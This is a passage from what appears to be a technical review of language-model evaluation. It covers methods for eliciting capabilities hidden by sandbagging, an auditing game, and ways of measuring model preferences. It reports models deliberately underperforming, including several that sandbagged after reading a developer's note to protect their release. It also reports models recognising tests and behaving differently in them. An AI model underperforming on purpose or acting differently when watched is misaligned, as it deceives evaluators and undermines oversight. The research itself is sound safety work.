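Here G is the number of groups, N is the number of attempts in each group, and p_g is the chance that one attempt in group g switches tools and wins. About one in ten runs learned the skill when S was 10, half when it was 35, and nine in ten when it was 80. At the lowest switch rates, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made switching even rarer. At one of those rates, 15 of 20 runs learned it once the researchers increased the budget four- or eightfold.

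A failed training run is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent. The model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would need about 4,400 groups of eight, or 35,000 attempts, to reach S = 35. That takes little compute for short puzzles but a great deal for agent tasks that use a million tokens each. The threshold of 35 comes from tiny models and changed with the training recipe, so evaluators shouldn't apply it directly. They can still estimate the success rate before training and report the expected number of successful groups.

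Success also depends on how the evaluator allocates the attempts. In the puzzle world, the model learned the skill in nine of ten runs when 102,400 attempts were divided into groups of 4 or 16, but in one of ten when the same number were divided into groups of 256. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from one of ten to all ten.

Another remedy is to help the model succeed. Redwood Research suggests having people name a strategy for the model to try, or write the missing actions themselves. Yang similarly gave an 8-billion-parameter model the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved. The help changed the model's behaviour during training, but Yang couldn't show that it improved results on new problems more than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

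## Comparing methods on models with known hidden abilities

A failed training run doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, so researchers can only grade an elicitation method on a model whose true ability they already know. They build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known property, in this case an ability that ordinary testing doesn't reveal.

The main worry behind this work is sandbagging, or strategic underperformance on a test. A developer can make a model sandbag, for example to avoid regulation, or the model can do it for its own reasons. Most model organisms reproduce only the underperformance, because they follow a trained rule about when to do badly and aren't trying to achieve anything by it.

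### The recovery measure

Recovery is the share of the hidden performance that a method brings back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{elicited} - \text{suppressed}}{\text{true} - \text{suppressed}}$$

Suppose a model scores 30% while its ability is hidden and 70% when the researchers unlock it. A method that raises the locked model's score to 60% has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75%. A method that lowers the score has negative recovery. Recovery is an unreliable measure when the gap between the locked and unlocked scores is small. If the gap is 10 points, a 5-point error in the elicited score changes the recovery by 50 percentage points.

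The "true" score is also uncertain, because researchers obtain it by unlocking the model, which is itself a form of elicitation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a model whose score on hacking exercises rose by 13 points when it was unlocked and by 35 points after training on one worked example, or about 270% of the gain from unlocking. Either the example taught the model something new, or unlocking didn't bring out everything it could do.

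### Fine-tuning on password-locked models

In 2024, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced the most widely used model organism, the password-locked model, which does a task well when the prompt contains a password and performs like a much weaker model when it doesn't. The researchers treated the score with the password as the model's true ability and tried to reach that score without the password. They locked models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, competition maths, explaining faults in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

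On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. The quality of the examples also mattered. When the examples came from the weaker Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own scores with the password, and more examples didn't close the gap. The paper notes that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples written by an earlier version of Claude.

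Fine-tuning usually helped on subjects beyond those in the examples. Training on one area of maths restored performance in the others, and this often worked even when each area had its own password. Examples from a subject where the model had never been locked helped much less.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation. It did worse in maths because the locked model produced too few correct answers for training to strengthen. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning depended on early successes in their puzzle world.

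### Prompting and the limits of small training sets

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations. It tested them on password-locked models and on a harder "circuit-broken" model, a locked model whose internal states had also been altered by further training. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in that comparison, prompting and fine-tuning revealed hidden abilities but steering didn't, and only fine-tuning worked on code generation.

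A later test of the same multiple-choice model organisms reversed part of that ranking. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad et al., 2026) compared methods on a password-locked Mistral model. The model answered 58% of questions correctly with five worked examples in the prompt, 57% when the researchers wrote the start of its answer, and only 28% after full fine-tuning.

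The training set probably explains much of this. The examples came from MMLU, whereas *The Elicitation Game* built its organisms with questions about hazardous knowledge. The main comparison by Niyigaba and colleagues also used only four examples, far below the few hundred needed for MMLU in the 2024 study. Results from so few examples vary a lot between runs. When the researchers told a Qwen model to underperform and then fine-tuned it, its MMLU score averaged 64% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. An evaluator with only a few examples should repeat the training several times and shouldn't assume that fine-tuning will beat a good prompt.

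### Editing activations

Le and colleagues traced the failure of steering to how it changes the activations. They recorded a locked model's activations with and without the password and took the difference between the two averages as a direction v. Their method, reference-grafting, changes the activations h in a few chosen layers to

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^{*}v$$

Here v has length 1, and t* is the average position along v when the model answers honestly. The formula replaces the model's current position along v with t*. Ordinary steering adds the same amount whatever the starting position, so it may add too little.

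In one small Qwen model, the locked state was at −28 along this direction and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had covered about 61% of the distance, roughly to +31, and then rose steeply. Steering that added 40 would move the model only to +12 and barely raise accuracy, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model lacked the ability.

Grafting recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance on school science questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 90–103% for fine-tuning. Grafting doesn't change the weights, and two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers were enough to find the direction. It also recovered 94% and 99% on two of the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, but 44% on a Gemma model. On models with locked programming ability, it recovered 92–105% for three models specialised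 in code and 39% for a general one.

The method needs a sample of honest behaviour from the model under test. Le and colleagues could get one by using the password, but an evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging has no password. The sample can come from a different task than the dangerous one. A direction found from honest answers to school science questions also recovered hidden ability on questions about hazardous biology. But the sample must involve the same cause of underperformance. A direction found by telling a model to do badly recovered about 0% on models that had learned to do badly in training. When the sample was obtained entirely without the password, recovery on the dangerous questions was only about 28%.

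Grafting failed on circuit-broken models. On the version that Le and colleagues built, its recovery was −11%, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. On the version from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89% when the researchers scored only the model's answer letter, but 35% when they let it write freely and required coherent text. The lower figure is more relevant because anyone who wanted to use the hidden ability would need coherent text.

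Niyigaba and colleagues edited attention heads, the components of each layer that pass information between tokens. They recorded every head's output on 400 questions under an honest prompt and again under a prompt to underperform. They then linked the heads whose outputs varied together most strongly, sorted them into groups, and picked out the heads that lost the most links within their group when the model underperformed. They set the output of those heads to zero at the last token before the answer.

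Switching off these heads raised a Mistral model's MMLU score from 24% to 53% and a Qwen model's from 27% to 65%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed either score. Across four models, the edit lowered scores by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly, so the gain didn't come from a general change in how the models answered questions.

The results were much weaker on the password-locked models. Niyigaba and colleagues had no password to elicit honest behaviour, so they used answers whose opening words they had written. Switching off heads added at most 1.4 points to the score from prompting. A version that also trained the selected heads scored about 52%, well above ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples but no better than the best prompts.

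### Adding noise to the weights

All the training methods above need correct answers or a way to recognise them. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that needs these only to score the model, not to change it. The method adds small random numbers to the model's weights and reruns the test at increasing levels of noise. Noise should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the ability, which raises the score.

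They divided the best score with noise by the score without it. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models answering honestly, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models they had told to underperform or had locked with a password. A simple classifier given only these ratios identified sandbagging correctly 96% of the time on models it wasn't trained on.

A model with a higher ratio can have lower recovery. A model that rises from 5% to 50% has a ratio of 10, but if its true score is 95%, the noise has recovered only half of its hidden performance. A model that rises from 40% to its true score of 60% has a ratio of 1.5 and a recovery of 100%. Taking the best of many noisy runs also favours lucky ones, which is probably why even honest models had ratios slightly above 1.

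Later tests of noise were less favourable. Le and colleagues measured a recovery of 0–3% from noise on their eleven password-locked models. Niyigaba and colleagues found that noise left the accuracy of locked Mistral models at about 16%, while prompting raised it to 50–58%. In the same paper, noise did help when a prompt caused the underperformance, for example raising a Qwen model from 27% to 56% on MMLU. Tice and colleagues had earlier found large gains on two password-locked models, so noise can undo some trained locks, but a lack of improvement is only weak evidence that a model is not sandbagging.

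### An auditing game

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding abilities. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether evaluators could find out without being told. A red team prepared five models for a trial game and five harder ones for the final. A blue team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

Two of the final five models were sandbaggers. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three did not sandbag. Two had quirks, such as using too many double negatives, and the third, Yew, was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was.

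In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It classified one model correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and declared Cedar the only model fit for release. The team may have overstated its confidence because the rules rewarded firm verdicts.

Much of the error came from prompting. Many prompts raised the honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers', including prompts that should have had no effect, such as Bible verses. Cedar improved less than Yew did. Reading transcripts also misled the team, who expected Yew to be more capable than a small model and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

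The best evidence came from probes, simple classifiers trained to tell honest from deceptive activations. Their scores for Cedar were clearly raised on many tasks. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each task, it fine-tuned a model on one solution written by a stronger model. Cedar's score rose sharply, and the team correctly changed its verdict on Cedar. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. It ran out of time to train any model on the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues did that training afterwards, and the result would probably have shown that Oak was hiding abilities.

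A single worked example removed the underperformance of both sandbagging models. But it also raised one honest model's score by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so a gain alone doesn't prove sandbagging. Sandbagging is therefore easier to remove than to detect. An evaluator measuring how dangerous a model is can report the higher score without deciding why the first one was low, but would have to rule out innocent explanations before accusing a developer of hiding something.

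The higher score still needs checking. Training on one game of tic-tac-toe brought most models close to 100%, because the computer opponent always replied the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. Training on other tasks worked against Cedar but not against Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task. Training the models not to refuse requests didn't improve either sandbagger.

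The experiment used ten organisms and a single blue team, so it can't give a detection rate. It does show that a competent team with full access to the weights can be confidently wrong. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the task being tested, as a precaution against sandbagging.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Access needed | Recovery | Known failures |
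|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Prompts, and permission to write the start of the answer | Worked on multiple-choice locks in *The Elicitation Game* | Locked code generation; raised honest models' scores as much as sandbaggers' |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Training access and correct examples | 90–103% on eleven locked models (Le and colleagues) | Weak or very few examples; at most 19% on one circuit-broken model |
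| Reinforcement learning | Training access and a scorer | Most of the gap in programming and code explanation | Tasks on which the locked model almost never succeeds |
| Noise injection | Permission to alter the weights | 0–3% on the same eleven models; much larger gains when a prompt caused the underperformance | Most trained locks tested |
| Reference-grafting | All activations and a sample of honest behaviour | 94–101% on the same eleven models | Circuit-broken models; a reference from a different kind of sandbagging |
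| Switching off attention heads | All activations and a contrast between honest and sandbagged answers | Gains of 29 and 38 points on MMLU for two models told to underperform | Added at most 1.4 points to prompting on password-locked models |

The percentages for fine-tuning, noise and grafting are comparable because they come from one paper that tested all three on the same models. The same paper introduced grafting, so its researchers had a strong reason to tune that method well. The other rows come from different model organisms and shouldn't be ranked against these three.

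### How far the results carry over

A trained lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that a model develops on its own. Researchers usually add the lock at the end, to an already capable model, and earlier studies found that such late training often makes only shallow changes. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* tested this by training some models with the lock from the start. These needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later. That was still a small number, but the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was to apply simple functions to a few digits.

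The paper lists other differences. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, whereas natural underperformance could depend on the context in complicated ways. The researchers had also trained their models to be especially good at the task before locking them, which may have made the hidden ability easier to elicit than it would normally be. The locked models also still made poor attempts at each task, which reinforcement learning could improve on.

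Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a model sandbagging for a reason might be easier or harder to detect than their model organisms. It might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, which the organisms had no need to do. Or it might adapt to the evaluator's methods, which the organisms couldn't do because they followed a fixed rule.

One result comes from a model that nobody had trained or told to underperform. Tice and colleagues asked Mistral Large to do its best on school maths problems, but first had it read some files, including one with a developer's note saying that the model would not be released if it did too well. The model solved 66.6% of 30 problems. Two versions with noise added to their weights solved all 30. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each noisy version had the original success rate, the chance of even one perfect score among 500 would be under 1%.

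This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model on 30 easy problems, and the researchers had arranged for the model to come across the motive. The evaluator also didn't need noise to discover what was happening, because the model wrote in its reasoning that it would give a wrong answer to protect its chances of release. Tice and colleagues expect that noise may work less well on harder tasks such as software engineering, where the ability may be more fragile.

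Tests on models with known hidden abilities are more useful for rejecting elicitation methods than for approving them. If a method can't recover an ability hidden by a simple lock, a low score obtained with that method is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability. Recovering the ability is a minimum test, which an evaluator can run by training a copy of the model being evaluated to hide its ability on the relevant task, then checking whether the planned method recovers it.

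### Models that recognise tests

A model can sandbag selectively only if something in the input indicates that underperforming would be advantageous. The developer's note gave Mistral Large this information. Tice and colleagues based their experiment on a 2024 one by Meinke and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 also underperformed after finding such a note. Tice and colleagues add that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so to be helpful, a goal it had acquired in training and not from the prompt.

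Models may also work out for themselves that they are being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite research from 2024 and work by Anthropic from 2025 as evidence that leading models can recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. They also cite evidence that models can imitate weaker systems on request and scheme in contrived scenarios, and conclude that current models have many of the abilities sandbagging requires. This does not show that models sandbag in ordinary tests, because a model can recognise a test and still do its best. Taylor and colleagues also think basic monitoring would probably catch a current model that tried to underperform.

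Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a small Qwen model answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. The model scored 85% without such a suggestion and 4% with one, even when the suggestion was worded in a way that was new to it. Grafting recovered 99% of the difference. But when they trained four models to underperform while writing out longer answers, no edit restored the ability and kept the text fluent in three of them.

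Evaluators can look for this behaviour by running the same tasks with and without signs of a test. This comparison would have exposed the Qwen model. The comparison fails if the model notices a sign that the evaluator missed, because that sign will be in both versions and the model will score low on both.

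## Measuring preferences through choices

Unlike capability questions, questions about preferences have no correct answers to score against, so evaluators look for a pattern in a large number of choices. They show the model two options at a time and make it pick one. They ask about each pair in both orders and repeat the question several times. Then they fit a scale that gives every option a number.

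The number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of options. Twelve options make 66 pairs, which comes to 6,600 questions if evaluators ask about each pair in both orders, with five wordings and ten repetitions of each. Five hundred options make 124,750 pairs, so evaluators with long lists ask about only some of the pairs.

### Turning choices into a scale

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each option a utility u. The chance of choosing option A over option B depends only on the difference between their utilities:

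$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

The probability of choosing one option over another is 50% when their utilities are equal, 73% when the first option's utility is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change these probabilities, so the evaluator has to pick a zero point. Some researchers convert the utilities to the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

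The evaluator can check the formula's predictions. Suppose a model picks A over B in 80% of trials (odds of 4 to 1) and B over C in 70% (odds of 7 to 3). Adding the utility differences is the same as multiplying the odds, so the odds of A over C should be 28 to 3, or about 90%. If the model picks A over C only 60% of the time, a single utility scale does not fit all three results. The model might be comparing A with B by how much work they involve, and A with C by how interesting they are. With ten trials per pair, chance alone would produce a mismatch this large about one time in seven, but with a hundred trials per pair, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

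Thurstone's model treats the utility of an option as a random quantity that takes a new value in every comparison. The values follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every option has the same σ, the two models nearly agree, and Thurstone's predicts 91% for A over C instead of 90%. They differ when some options have a wider spread than others. Suppose A and B both have a mean of 2 and C has a mean of 0, while σ is 1 for A and C but 3 for B. A and B then tie, yet A beats C 92% of the time and B beats C only 74% of the time. Bradley–Terry can't reproduce this, because under that formula two options that tie must do equally well against a third. A wide spread suits an option that the model rates inconsistently, perhaps because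 its description is vague. But even this flexibility wouldn't save the earlier example. Given 80% and 70%, Thurstone's model requires at least 70% for A over C, so an observed 60% rules it out too.

At 60%, A is still ahead of C, so the three results fit a single order. If a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no order would fit. Preferences without such cycles are transitive. Researchers usually test transitivity by repeatedly drawing three options at random and counting how often the choices form a cycle. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

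Questions about money allow a stricter test, because the amounts have to add up. If one flight is worth $50 more than a second, and the second is worth $30 more than a third, the first should be worth $80 more than the third. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies this test to models that estimate a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotel rooms from a written description. It checks whether any single set of dollar values could reproduce all the average answers, and finds that the models' judgments are not self-consistent. A model that passed could still be wrong about the person's preferences.

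### Separating preference from position

Many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Suppose a model picks A 90% of the time when A is first and 40% of the time when A is second. The evaluator can add a term α to the Bradley–Terry formula for the pull of the first position:

$$P(A \mid A \text{ first}) = \sigma(d+\alpha), \qquad P(A \mid A \text{ second}) = \sigma(d-\alpha)$$

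Here d is the utility difference between A and B, and σ now stands for the logistic function. The two observed rates correspond to 2.20 and −0.41 on the logistic scale. Half their sum gives d = 0.90, and half their difference gives α = 1.30. Without any pull from position, the model would choose A about 71% of the time. The pull is strong enough that the model would choose the first of two equally attractive options 79% of the time. An evaluator who used only one order would have reported either a strong preference for A or a mild preference for B.

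A simpler correction is to average the two rates, which gives 65%. This understates the preference because, when the bias is strong, the preference affects fewer choices.

Neither correction works well if the model picks the first option every time. Averaging the two orders then gives 50%, which looks like indifference, but the bias toward the first option could be hiding a real preference. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argue in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that models forced to choose express indifference by always picking the first option. GPT-4o picked whichever came first when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always took the money at $10,000 and always took the car at $1,000. They also found that averaging the two orders made the fitted scale much better at predicting choices not used to fit it.

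A constant bias towards the first option would explain both findings equally well. It would determine the choice when preferences are weak but not when they are strong, and averaging over both orders would largely cancel it. Averaging is good practice under either explanation, but evaluators can't use it to measure how much real preference the bias has hidden.

### Coherent choices about states of the world

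Mazeika and colleagues ran the largest early experiment of this kind. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and presented them in pairs to 18 open and 5 proprietary models. The prompt asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer and allowed only the reply "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, averaged the answers over both orders of the two options, and fitted Thurstone's model to the results. To reduce the number of questions, they focused on pairs whose fitted utilities were close and on options they had rarely tested.

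Larger models made more coherent choices. For the largest, fewer than 1% of random triplets of options formed a cycle. The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately in models with higher MMLU scores. Simple classifiers could estimate the utilities from a model's activations, and were more accurate for larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

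The most widely discussed result in "Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) was an exchange rate between lives in different countries. For each country, the paper fitted the utility a model assigned to saving N people with the curve U = a ln N + b, then calculated how many people from one country had the same utility as one person from another. It reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

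Critics took the order effects as a sign that the preferences were weak or were just habits of answering. Mazeika and colleagues added the argument about indifference in reply.

Another objection was that the models might have interpreted the question differently from the researchers. One critic reran the published code and found that GPT-4o-mini could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the one it would rather hear. News can carry information beyond the event itself. Hearing that someone in the United States survived malaria suggests that malaria may be spreading there, so a person who values all lives equally could still prefer to hear of a survivor in Nigeria. When the critic rewrote the options so that each one also stated who would die, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions, although some differences remained.

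The paper's first author replied that the experiment used terminal illness, which occurs everywhere, so the news would reveal little about a country. He added that stating the deaths describes different states of the world, so the utilities should be expected to change. He also reported that the exchange rates came much closer to one to one when the models could reason before answering.

The exchange rates are also fragile because they depend exponentially on the difference between b₁ and b₂. If two countries have the same a, one life from the first equals exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives from the second, so halving the difference turns a rate of ten into the square root of ten, or about three. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different labels for the options, typing errors and long stretches of unrelated programming text. But such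 correlations depend mostly on large differences, such as the one between a kayak and an asteroid, and can stay high even if the gap between two similar options halves. The experiment gives good evidence that models rank outcomes consistently when the question keeps the same form. The ten-to-one rate shrank with a clearer question and with reasoning, so it is not a preference in the sense of a tendency that holds across wordings.

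Critics also doubted that answers to a questionnaire predict what a model would do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested one version of this doubt. They fitted utilities for seven newer models in the same way, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

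The judges could detect differences in effort, since they preferred the model's work 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged it to do well. Models also wrote worse entries when the sponsor's cause was harmful. So the fitted utilities did not predict effort on tasks where effort could vary. They might still predict other behaviour, such as which of two available actions a model takes.

### Choosing between tasks

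Evaluators can also ask a model which of two tasks it would rather do. This is closer to the model's ordinary work than choosing between states of the world. One experiment gave GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs from a list of twelve tasks. Ten came from Anthropic's tests of Claude, and included writing a short philosophical poem, designing a water filter and planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The experimenter used five wordings, fitted a Bradley–Terry scale to the choices and set "Do nothing" to zero, so a positive rating means a model would choose the task over doing nothing.

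The two models agreed on which tasks were better than nothing, but the sizes of their ratings sometimes differed substantially. The ratings also depended on the reply format. In one version the models could answer freely and another model identified their choice, while in the other the software restricted their replies to the two options. Each task's rating had the same sign in both versions, but for some tasks the confidence intervals did not overlap. Part of the difference arose because both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could answer freely, which left little data on those tasks.

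The experiment also tested whether ratings add up. If they do, and a poem rates 2 and a water filter rates 1, doing one after the other should rate 3. The ratings of two-task sequences rose with the sum of the separate ratings, but not in exact proportion. Haiku 4.5 rated "Do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences made of those same tasks. Two pleasant tasks may be too much work together, in which case a task's rating depends on what it is paired with.

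*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the chosen one immediately. In one test, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. They chose the short version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when the outputs were the same length. In a second test, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. The effect was 310 Elo points, meaning a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar baseline question only about 14% of the time.

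Almost every model most preferred a set of questions that Wang and colleagues call "leisure". To make these questions, the team let models write whatever they liked, then had a language model invent questions that would lead to similar texts. The alternatives were real questions from the website Quora. The models also preferred well-written questions in general, so some of their apparent preference for leisure questions may be a preference for good writing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can coincide with some other feature that drives the choice.

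Wang and colleagues' results partly support the claim that coherence grows with capability. On the Quora questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). Strong position effects can create cycles by themselves, so the team repeated the analysis without the six models that had them. The correlation was then −0.60, but the rank correlation weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On a set of professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for predicting choices, but the filtered results are more relevant to showing that stronger models have more settled values, since a model that habitually picks the first option isn't expressing a value.

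### Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from preferences

The malaria example is one case of a general difficulty, which is that a choice depends on what the chooser expects as well as on what it prefers. Suppose a model has to say whether a patient is ill. Calling a healthy patient ill is a false positive, with cost c_FP, and missing an illness is a false negative, with cost c_FN. If the model gives illness a probability p, the expected cost of answering "ill" is (1 − p)c_FP and that of answering "healthy" is p c_FN. "Ill" is the cheaper answer when

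$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} > 1$$

A model that answers "ill" may give illness a probability just over 50% and treat a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. Or it may give illness a probability just over 10% and treat a missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Observing its answers for more patients doesn't show which explanation is right, because every decision stays the same if we double the odds of illness for every patient and halve how bad a missed illness is relative to a false alarm.

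Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore measure the belief separately. They give a model a patient's details and ask for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they give it the same details and ask for a decision, which can be "ill", "healthy" or to defer. They then assume that the model usually picks the option with the lowest expected cost L, but not always:

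$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-L(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-L(a')}}$$

For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the negative of expected cost as the utility. Deferring has its own fixed cost. A computer searches for the three costs that make the observed decisions most likely. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, because the formula sets the amount of randomness by convention.

Suppose the fitted penalties are 1 for a false positive, 9 for a false negative and 0.5 for deferring. If a patient has a 30% chance of illness, answering "ill" has an expected penalty of 0.7 and answering "healthy" 2.7, so the model should defer. At 60%, the expected penalty for "ill" falls to 0.4, making it the best choice.

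Yamin and colleagues applied the method to heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They also asked the models directly what costs they would use. The table shows how often each model chose the decision with the lowest expected cost, based on its stated probability and a given set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted after its own probability was added to the prompt |
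|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The costs that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than random guessing among three options. The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because the method chooses them to match the decisions. In some tests the models also deferred almost every time, which makes their decisions easy to fit. Still, the gap is large for three of the four models, so their reported priorities would have misled a hospital that relied on them.

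The last column shows that reminding a model of its own probability improved consistency but also changed the fitted costs. The models deferred less often, as if deferring had a higher cost. The inferred preference therefore depends on whether the prompt mentions a probability. Explicit instructions about costs also worked imperfectly. When the researchers told GPT-5 which costs to use, its fitted ratios moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

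### Checking the stated probability

The inferred costs depend on how closely the model's stated probabilities match the ones it acts on. Yamin and colleagues added random errors that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% on average, and the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5%. A systematic error would distort the ratio more. If a model always states half the odds that it acts on, the fitted ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs will be about twice the true one.

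*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much of the same team, offers two ways to check whether a model's stated probabilities match the beliefs behind its decisions. The first compares patients to whom the model gives the same chance of illness, such as 30%. If those it diagnosed as ill turn out to be ill more often than those it diagnosed as healthy, its decisions used information that the stated probability left out. The second checks whether the model diagnoses illness more often as its stated probability rises. Both checks are necessary, because a model that answered and decided at random would pass the first. The team found that stated probabilities did not perfectly summarize the beliefs that the models' decisions revealed, but that the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

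These checks assume that the costs depend only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill. If the costs could also depend on every detail of the case, any behaviour would count as rational, since we could always say that the model preferred whatever it did for that patient.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presented equivalent decisions as a probability threshold, a pair of costs and a bet. Models' choices varied systematically across all three, as they would if the models had degrees of belief. But models didn't always make the choice implied by their stated probability and the rule in the prompt. Stated probabilities are therefore a useful guide to the direction of a model's beliefs, but less reliable for calculating exact costs.

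*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model which losses to assign to outcomes and uses tasks with known correct probabilities. An evaluator can then tell whether a bad decision came from a wrong probability or from a failure to apply the losses. However, the experiment doesn't measure which losses the model would apply if nobody specified them.

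## Measuring preferences through behaviour that costs something

The scales in the previous section measure how consistently a model picks one option over another, but even a slight preference can be perfectly consistent. Someone who finds tea a little nicer than coffee may order tea every time, but switch to coffee if tea costs a pound more. Researchers in animal welfare therefore judge the strength of a preference by what the animal will give up or put up with to satisfy it.

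*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2009 experiment in which Elwood and Appel gave electric shocks of different strengths to hermit crabs living in good or poor shells. On average, the crabs left poor shells at 15 volts and good shells at 17.7 volts.

A fixed reflex would have driven the crabs out of any shell at the same voltage, so the difference suggests that they weighed the shock against the shell. The main difficulty in using this method on a language model is finding something the model can give up.

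### Points against pain and pleasure

Keeling and colleagues adapted the method to text. They told nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3, that they would get that many points, and that they should aim for as many points as possible. They also said that choosing 3 would bring momentary pain, and described its intensity either with a number from 1 to 10 or with a phrase from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a second experiment, they instead said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. Avoiding the pain or getting the pleasure meant giving up one point. The team ran each version 50 times per model. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model chose 3 every time.

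To find where a model switched, the team fitted a logistic curve to its choices at each intensity x:

$$P(\text{chooses 3}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x), \qquad x^{*} = -\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1}$$

At the switching point x*, the model takes the full points half the time. The slope β₁ measures how sharply it switches. On the numbered pain scale, the slope was −2.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so one level above the switching point the chance of taking the full points falls from 50% to about 6%. For GPT-4o, with a slope of −1.61, it falls to about 17%.

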